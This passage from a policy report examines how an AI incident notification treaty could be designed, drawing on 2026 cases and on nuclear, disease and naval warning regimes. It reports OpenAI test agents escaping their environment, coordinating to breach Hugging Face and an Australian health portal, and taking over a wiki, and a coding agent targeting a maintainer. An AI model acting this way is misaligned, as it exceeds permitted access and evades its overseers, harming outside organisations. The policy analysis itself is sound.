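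The less demanding standard should be enough for a reporting treaty, and drafters do not need to wait for the experts to agree about chips. They could begin with sales records, satellite images and a few site visits, and add location checks if the technology proves reliable.

### Declarations that nobody checks

Even if governments sign an agreement with no verification, outsiders could compare the declarations with public data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only about 15 per cent of the total, although it searched only for large facilities. Because outsiders know much less about where the chips are than about who owns them, locations would be the most valuable part of a declaration and the hardest to check from public sources.

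An unchecked list of sites is most useful when the sender has little reason to lie, as with commercial data centres that companies have already announced. It also makes other evidence easier to use, because an analyst can compare a listed address with a satellite image in far less time than it takes to search a whole country. A government that leaves out a large site risks losing some credibility, since it does not know whether its rival's intelligence agencies have already found the site.

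A declaration also gives other governments something specific to ask about. If a country's declared total is far below estimates based on chip sales, they can request an explanation under a clause such as Article 10 of the model agreement. They may learn that the estimates were wrong.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that verification could begin with self-reporting and with records that are hard to falsify, because on-chip devices will take years to develop and install. If operators keep such records from the start, future inspectors could use them to check old declarations.

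Unchecked declarations are least reliable as evidence that something does not exist. A government can reasonably use a rival's list to learn about sites it had missed, or to correct an exaggerated estimate. It would take a much greater risk by cutting its own defences because the list showed no large military cluster.

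## What would an incident notification agreement have to specify?

A warning about an AI incident may be useful for only a few hours, whereas a list of data centres stays roughly accurate for months. An incident notification agreement therefore has to settle in advance which events require a warning, how soon a government must send it, what it must contain and who will receive it. Each government also needs a law that makes companies report to it. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI agents, can be used to test these clauses.

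### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, the AI safety research organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Press reports give different numbers of agents because they count different things. According to Shivam's summary of both investigations, *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

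In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The Hugging Face dates below come from Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

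| | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the system | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the system's owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of it | 21 July | 23 September |

In the Australian case, 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, and another 29 passed before the company told anyone in Australia. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that. OpenAI later conceded that it should have notified the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

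### The IAPS design

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, presents a design for such a channel and argues that the existing lines are too slow and lack people who understand AI. A call on the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. Calls can also go unanswered during political disputes, as they did on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

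Their channel would be bilateral, because these two countries lead in frontier AI and two parties are easier to coordinate than many. It would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run it, since governments tend to cut off military contacts first in a dispute. Officials would exchange routine messages so that they knew the system before an emergency. The channel would cover only risks that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by states, and would not use this one to argue about who was responsible.

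Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers, which would determine when the governments use the channel and how it works. Their provisional version doesn't define the tiers, but it draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, describes information sharing as continuous and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Incident response means dealing with the event. An agreement could use the same division, with routine exchanges on the lowest tier, formal warnings on the middle tier, and emergency consultation on the highest.

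A later IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026), would place notification inside a standing dialogue. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren propose military as well as civilian subgroups, and would adapt existing defence channels for physical accidents involving military AI.

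The bilateral design leaves a gap because a line between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning to Canberra. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a wider framework convention to the UN General Assembly that would start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). The two designs could coexist, since a country can send the same warning to several others.

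### What counts as an incident?

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition suits an emergency line but would exclude the Australian case. The OECD's definition requires only that harm has occurred. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that other definitions include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

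It is easier to define an incident by what happened than by how powerful the model was. A hospital under attack by an AI agent is unlikely to know which model is behind it or how much compute its developer used. Drafters who still wanted to cover only the most powerful models would have some common ground, because South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out advanced systems at around 10^26 FLOP, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

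### A test of eight criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They wrote eight criteria for an official to apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military systems, exclude it?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its parameters, or did its developer lose control of it?
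4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. What harm has occurred, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of the scale?
6. Do countries have to work together to contain it?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Either a yes to the third question or severe harm that spreads across borders leads to "escalate", which means that governments need to coordinate. Near misses and milder cross-border incidents lead to an "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help. Officials discard the rest.

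| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked state group used Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Researchers found the database of Moltbook, an AI agent platform, exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
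| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of a wider risk, without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the event |
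| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Common pattern, cross-border spread, lasting damage |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Common pattern, cross-border spread, lasting damage |

The test shows where rules can fail, but not how often. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria themselves and applied them by judgment to ten cases. The results for the Grok images and the psychological harm case look uncertain, because both met the severity criterion without reaching the "severe" level in any single category of harm.

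Probably none of the five escalated incidents would belong in Elmgren and Koh's channel. States or state-linked groups carried out three of them, and the other two built up over many small events. Criteria that suit a domestic regulator may therefore be much too broad for an emergency line between rivals.

### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents. The most important for a treaty is waiting for proof of harm. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer can detect the theft but not what the thieves do with the parameters, so it may never learn that it should have reported the incident. Gomez and colleagues would require a warning before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible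 harm is likely, and no one party can see both the danger and its results. International health rules already take this approach to smallpox, requiring notification of even a single case.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much warning an early trigger could give. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team knew by 26 May that models under test had reached the open internet, 46 days before the agents reached Hugging Face. But a duty to warn foreign governments every time a model leaves its test environment could produce many minor warnings. It would be better for developers to report every such incident to their own government, which would pass on only those with possible effects abroad.

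Rules also miss incidents by assessing them one at a time. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 of the images an hour. A single image might rate two or three on the severity scale, while millions together rate four or five. EU rules for financial firms deal with this by counting computer incidents with the same root cause together.

An incident notification agreement would have to specify the period over which officials count intrusions as well as the threshold, because both affect whether a warning is required. Suppose an agreement requires a warning once AI agents have entered ten foreign organisations without permission. Agents with the same fault enter four on day 1, three on day 25 and five on day 50. If officials count everything within 30 days, the highest total is eight and no warning is required, but within 60 days the total is twelve, so the third event triggers a warning.

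Grouping also requires someone to see all the incidents. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. A regulator with reports on the wiki, the Australian portal and Hugging Face could have treated them as one recurring problem. The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* adds that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and a government would need reports from all of these companies to spot a fault they share.

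The EU's AI Act sets a threshold that is hard to apply, because it counts certain violations of fundamental rights that a developer cannot easily detect in its data. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm is clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's financial rules, which use numbers that officials can check within a day, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two member states.

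Finally, some harms are continuous, with no distinct event to report. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule based on events would apply either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of such harms and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. These reports would fit better in a treaty's routine exchanges than in its emergency warnings.

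### What companies must report at home

Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting because developers are often the first to see a dangerous event but have the least reason to report it. The main laws and rules, as adopted, set very different reporting deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, usually to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or disruption of critical infrastructure |
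| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours |
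| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to the internet regulator or other authorities | For serious incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure and 4 for most other operators |

China has the shortest deadlines, but its rules concern security failures on networks, so they may not cover a model that misbehaves without disrupting a network. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its other requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Under the two American laws, reports go to state offices, and a federal official running an international channel would need a quick way to get those reports.

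SB 53 probably would not have covered either OpenAI incident, since nobody died or was injured. The law does have one trigger that requires no harm, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But that trigger excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that escaped from a hacking test met those conditions.

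Australia had no reporting duty that applied. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the portal incident, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. Accepting them did not create a reporting rule or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

### Deadlines and the first message

A warning passes from company to government and then from government to government, and the agreement should set a deadline for each stage. If OpenAI had had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face incident and the US government another 24 to pass the warning on, it would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. With 24 hours for each stage, it would have been due on 21 July. Even the longer deadlines would have brought a much earlier warning in the Australian case, where OpenAI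 waited four weeks.

With so little time, the first message can contain only the basics. It should state what happened and when, which countries may be affected, whether the event is still under way, what the developer has done to contain it, and how certain the sender is. It should give times in Coordinated Universal Time because local dates can differ. The agent accessed the Australian portal before dawn on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, and news reports give both dates.

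The message should also say explicitly that it is reporting an incident. OpenAI's email to Services Australia began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. An official reading quickly could have taken it for a routine tip about a software fault.

Follow-up messages can correct the first one. On 29 July, eight days after its announcement, OpenAI was still checking the effects on other organisations. That day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked another affected system to the project behind the test the agents had been taking. Technical detail also belongs in later messages. Pustozerova and colleagues, with input from 23 experts, recommend recording an agent's memory, its level of autonomy and the tools it used. Investigators need these records to reconstruct a long series of actions. The AI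 Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for problems that build up slowly.

### Who receives the warning

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check, and a weekend passed before they began to verify the report. An agreement can prevent this by naming an office that is open day and night and must acknowledge each message.

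Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle notifications for the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main contact with frontier developers. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar centre for nuclear risks. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has become the lead AI regulator. Each pairing combines diplomats, who can reach the other government, with specialists who can judge a technical report. The Asia Society warns that US agencies lose many of their leaders every four years, so the agreement should name offices rather than people. Regular test messages would help new staff learn the procedure.

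### Confidentiality and blame

A warning can be dangerous if it tells others how to repeat an attack. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried that reports might leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. The first message should therefore leave out technical details that a recipient doesn't need for its own defence. The rule against passing information to third parties suits compute declarations but needs an exception here, because a government that learns of a threat to hospitals must be able to warn them.

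Aviation investigators encourage honest reports despite the legal risk by studying accidents and near misses to prevent new ones, without assigning blame. Australia is considering more limited protection. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some relief from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Full immunity would go too far, since a negligent company could escape punishment just by reporting first. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report itself but let prosecutors use evidence they find by other means.

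An incident notification agreement could leave some warnings voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Under a purely voluntary treaty, however, a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether there was no incident or another party chose not to report one. If the treaty required parties to report a short list of incidents, the absence of a report would be better evidence that none of those incidents had occurred. Parties could still share anything else they chose.

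### Model clauses

The following illustrative text combines the options above.

*Agreement on Notification of Serious AI Incidents*

1. Each government will warn the others when it learns that an AI system developed or operated on its territory has acted outside its developer's control on computers belonging to others, or that someone has stolen the parameters of an advanced model. It will do so whether or not harm has occurred, if the event has affected another party or could do so.
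2. It may also send warnings about near misses and other events.
3. Incidents with the same cause within 90 days count as one.
4. Companies must report such events to their government within 24 hours of discovery. The government will send a warning within a further 24 hours.
5. The first warning will give the time, the type of system, the countries that may be affected, the steps taken so far and the sender's degree of certainty.
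6. The sender will provide an update within three days and then every week until the incident is over. The governments concerned will review it together within 60 days.
7. Each government will name a civilian office that is open at all hours, acknowledges warnings within an hour and takes part in a monthly test.
8. Recipients will keep warnings confidential, except from people who need them to protect their systems.
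9. A warning is not an admission of responsibility, and no party will use it as evidence in a legal claim.
10. The agreement does not cover deliberate acts by states. The parties will handle military incidents through military channels.

### The two incidents under different triggers

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | No warning | No warning |
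| Danger that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Doubtful | No warning |
| A model leaves its test environment | Warning from late May | Unclear |
| Article 1 of the model clauses | Warning from 19 July, if effects abroad were possible | Warning from 12 August |

If the United States and China had been parties to the model agreement, OpenAI would have had until 20 July to inform the US government about the Hugging Face incident, and the US government would have had until 21 July to inform the Chinese government. American officials could have argued that no warning was due because, as Sherman (2026) describes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an American model had entered an American company. But developers in many countries use Hugging Face, and on 19 July OpenAI could hardly have ruled out effects elsewhere. The words "could do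 so" in Article 1 would therefore favour a warning, although the Chinese government would have received it on the same day as everyone else.

The Australian case is clearer, because the agent entered a foreign government's system. If the United States and Australia had been parties, OpenAI would have had to notify the US government by 13 August, and the US government would have had to notify the Australian government by the 14th, 27 days before the email arrived. A deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done. OpenAI found the incident only by going back through the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. To catch such an event sooner, a government would have to require developers to monitor agents as they run, a conduct rule that goes beyond what most notification agreements would include.

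## How have agreements to give notice of accidents, outbreaks and naval incidents performed?

Older agreements to give warning have a mixed record. Dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies fell by more than half after the two governments agreed on rules and yearly meetings. Officials now discover disease outbreaks faster than they did in the 1990s, although the treaty on outbreaks may explain only part of the change. Governments have rarely invoked the convention on nuclear accidents. Chinese leaders have refused or delayed most of the crisis calls that American officials have reported making.

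### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public statement until the evening of 28 April. By then staff at a Swedish power station had found fallout on a worker's shoes, and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation.

The treaty that followed took five months. Experts in Vienna agreed on a draft in about four weeks that summer, and IAEA member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It entered into force on 27 October because it needed only three states' consent and a thirty-day wait, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

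The duty arises when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and then send them the details they need to protect people.

The convention covers power stations, fuel plants and reactors on warships, but it imposes no duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would probably have refused one, because a report could reveal where they kept the weapons. Article 3 lets governments choose whether to report other accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all made a political commitment to report weapons accidents. The convention has no inspectors and no penalty for failing to report.

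Governments have very rarely made formal notifications under the convention. They share more than this suggests, because they usually send reports through an IAEA system that also handles minor events, without invoking the convention. Accidents with serious effects abroad are also rare. Japan began informing the IAEA within hours of the earthquake that disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, but it could hardly have hidden that disaster.

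A 2017 release was a harder test. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, and no government reported an accident. European laboratories compared their readings with wind patterns and estimated a release of roughly 250 terabecquerels, most likely from the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

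Even if Mayak was the source, lawyers could dispute whether Russia broke the convention. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that the release did not matter for their safety. The convention leaves that judgment to the government of the country where the release occurred, which has the most reason to stay quiet. In both 1986 and 2017, other countries learned of the release from their own instruments. The convention's main contribution is to give each government a known office to contact, and the IAEA tests these contacts in regular exercises.

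### Disease outbreaks

On 11 February 2003, China reported 300 cases of the respiratory disease SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO). It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, 87 days earlier. SARS spread to 29 countries, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. Governments had already been trying to revise the old health regulations, and the outbreak made that work more urgent, according to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*.

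The result was the International Health Regulations of 2005, a binding agreement in force since June 2007. Annex 2 contains a flow chart for deciding what to report. National officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new type of human influenza requires notification, so officials can skip the questions for these diseases.

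WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources, and a government must reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about one. But WHO cannot send investigators without the government's consent or punish it for staying silent. Many governments would probably have rejected the regulations if they had given WHO these powers. The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts when officials have assessed the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

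Two studies measured how long the world takes to learn of an outbreak. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) examined outbreaks that WHO had verified. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the analysis by five years.

| | Chan and colleagues, 1996–2009 | Kluberg and colleagues, 1996–2014 |
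|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 281 | 347 |
| Median time from start to discovery | 23 days | 20 days |
| Median time from start to public report | 32 days | 32 days |
| Average yearly improvement, discovery | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Average yearly improvement, public report | 6.2% | 2.5% |

Because the medians cover whole periods, they hide much of the change within them. In MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, a researcher on the first study said that the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

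Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the regulations took effect. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was 84 per cent more likely to be discovered on any given day. The daily chance of a public report rose by 18 per cent, which could be due to chance. When they repeated the comparison using other years as the dividing point, discovery improved most with the division at June 2005, two years before the regulations took effect.

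This timing makes it hard to credit the legal duty with the improvement. Governments adopted the regulations in May 2005 and may have begun preparing then, but SARS had already frightened them into improving their surveillance, and the internet was making outbreaks easier to notice. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet use and a freer press to faster reporting. Regional differences also point to causes other than the law. The median time to discovery was 5 days in the Western Pacific and 27 in Africa, although countries in both regions had the same duty.

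Neither study measures compliance with the 24-hour rule, because a government can notify WHO in confidence before anyone informs the public. The data also leave out any outbreak that a government permanently concealed. They do suggest that detection of outbreaks improved more than their announcement, which is the step a duty to notify should mainly affect.

The regulations may have helped more by requiring countries to build up their ability to detect disease. The deadline was June 2012, and several countries in East and Southeast Asia were not yet ready in 2011. But China expanded its influenza network from 63 laboratories in 2005 to 441 in 2009, though fear of bird flu also gave it a reason to expand.

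Earlier notice doesn't always change the outcome. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, faster testing of samples from California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, according to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States, so containment was unlikely. But without international communication, the world might have taken much longer to recognise the pandemic.

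The dispute over COVID-19 is about when the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO began. On 31 December 2019, the health authority in the Chinese city of Wuhan posted a notice about unexplained pneumonia, which WHO staff found online. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. China maintains that it gave prompt notice. Critics reply that doctors in Wuhan had recognised the danger before the health authority posted its notice, and that China did not confirm spread between people until 20 January. Because there is no agreed time at which officials finished their assessment, outsiders cannot say exactly when the 24 hours ran out.

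WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but the United States had rejected them. WHO still cannot investigate without consent or penalise a late report.

### Incidents at sea

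In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other and aircraft from both sides flew dangerously close to ships. The U.S. Naval Institute cites the historian David Winkler, who attributes these incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets closer together. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

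The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It is binding and consists mostly of conduct rules. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, and neither side may simulate attacks on the other. The agreement also requires advance notice of exercises and other actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes these terms in detail.

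U.S. and Soviet negotiators made agreement easier by leaving out the size of the fleets and the weapons they carried. The Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines too, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Naval staff did most of the work in two sessions of nine days each.

Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures are suspiciously round and come second-hand from a retired American admiral, with no yearly counts or definition of an incident. Other sources also report a decline, including the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), which describes a substantial drop over the first decade.

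Several things besides the agreement could have reduced the number of incidents. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. New international rules on collisions are a weaker explanation for the early decline, because they did not take effect until 1977. The Soviet navy also gained prestige from dealing with the American navy as an equal, which the Soviet army could not do, so Soviet admirals had their own reason to protect the arrangement.

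Better evidence for the agreement comes from periods when relations were bad. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships obstructed American and Japanese recovery work. The American fleet commander recalled that the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped.

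The yearly review also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days, and its leaders considered postponing the next meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to complain and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment ended after Americans raised them at these meetings. The Americans in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

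These accounts come from people on the American side who had some reason to praise the agreement. But they describe specific complaints followed by specific changes, at a time when better relations cannot explain the changes.

The rules worked less well where the two governments disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be somewhere. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed. Dangerous flying also continued. In April 2016, a Russian jet passed an estimated 30 feet from an American destroyer in the Baltic, and in June the two navies reaffirmed the agreement, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). They were still holding consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

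### Crisis calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a presidential telephone link in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. Neither agreement requires the other side to answer. The table draws on *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) and, for 2009, on *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014).

| Year | Event | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
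| 2001 | American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships | The US defence secretary did not use the defence link |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | Neither side appears to have used the defence link |
| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | The top American general reached his counterpart and reassured him |
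| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | American defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the call |

American officials tried to make contact in five of these seven cases and got through promptly in one. Failed calls may attract more publicity than successful ones, so the true success rate could be higher.

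Accounts of the 2001 US-China aircraft collision differ. Pacific Forum (2022) says the silence lasted 24 hours and the presidential line was not used. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. Bush may have called by other means, in which case the episode is weak evidence about the hotline.

Calls on the defence link normally require 48 hours' notice, but an annex published by the USC US-China Institute lets either side request one without notice during a crisis. The other side still has to agree. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes four stages, in which officials notify the other side, agree to talk, fix a time and hold the call. Chinese officials need approval at each stage.

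China also has reasons not to answer hotline calls. Chinese analysts fear that a dependable hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Refusing a call also shows displeasure. In 2020, by contrast, China believed an attack might be coming and wanted to hear what the United States intended. Border commanders in China and India have at least six lines that work without the 48-hour procedure, so China has no general objection to quick calls.

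Talks about safety at sea have lasted longer. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the US and China signed in 1998, provides for regular meetings between officers but contains no rules for crises. Its critics describe it as an agreement to talk about talking. The two countries took eight years to arrange their first joint exercise under it and held no meetings in 2007. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest round was held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officers reviewed how both sides had followed a set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air, a political commitment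 dating from 2014.

The talks have survived, but it is hard to show that they made encounters safer. An American admiral said in July 2013 that American and Chinese forces were behaving more professionally around each other, yet a dangerous encounter between military aircraft followed in August 2014. The underlying dispute also differs from the Soviet one. Both Cold War navies wanted to sail the world's oceans freely, whereas China wants American surveillance ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast. At a meeting in 2010, Chinese officers said that any collision would be the Americans' fault for being there. A purely naval agreement would also not cover many of the vessels involved. When five Chinese ships obstructed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, only one of them belonged to the navy.

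### Conditions for a working channel

Regular meetings help because skipping one requires a deliberate decision. In 1980, for example, the US Navy could have avoided meeting Soviet officers only by cancelling a review that both sides expected. Routine use of a channel, which Elmgren and Koh recommend for AI, does not by itself make leaders willing to talk. American and Chinese defence chiefs were using their link for ordinary conversations by 2013, but it still failed in 2022 and 2023.

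Specialists can settle problems that political leaders would turn into disputes, provided they have the authority to act. American and Soviet naval officers could agree to change how ships and pilots behaved, but China's defence minister commands no forces, and lower-ranking Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they speak to Americans on their own initiative. Freeman and McFarland therefore support a proposal for a text-based line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without replying to its contents. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, which gave leaders time to think before they answered.

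A government has more reason to give its own account of an incident first if it expects others to find out. Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident, WHO staff found the Wuhan notice for themselves, and at sea the crews on both sides saw what happened. This incentive is weaker for AI warnings, including those the 2026 channel is meant to carry, because the victim of an intrusion may not notice it, as happened with the Australian portal. Even when others detect an incident, they may not get an explanation. European laboratories could measure the ruthenium in 2017, but they could not make anyone explain where it came from.

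Governments also report less readily if reporting loses them money or harms their reputation. American and Soviet officers discussed violations in private, so admitting one did not lead to public humiliation. But when South Africa promptly told WHO in November 2021 that its scientists had identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify restrictions that go well beyond WHO's advice, but there is no penalty for failing to do so.

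## How have agreements to report weapons, pollution and human rights records performed?

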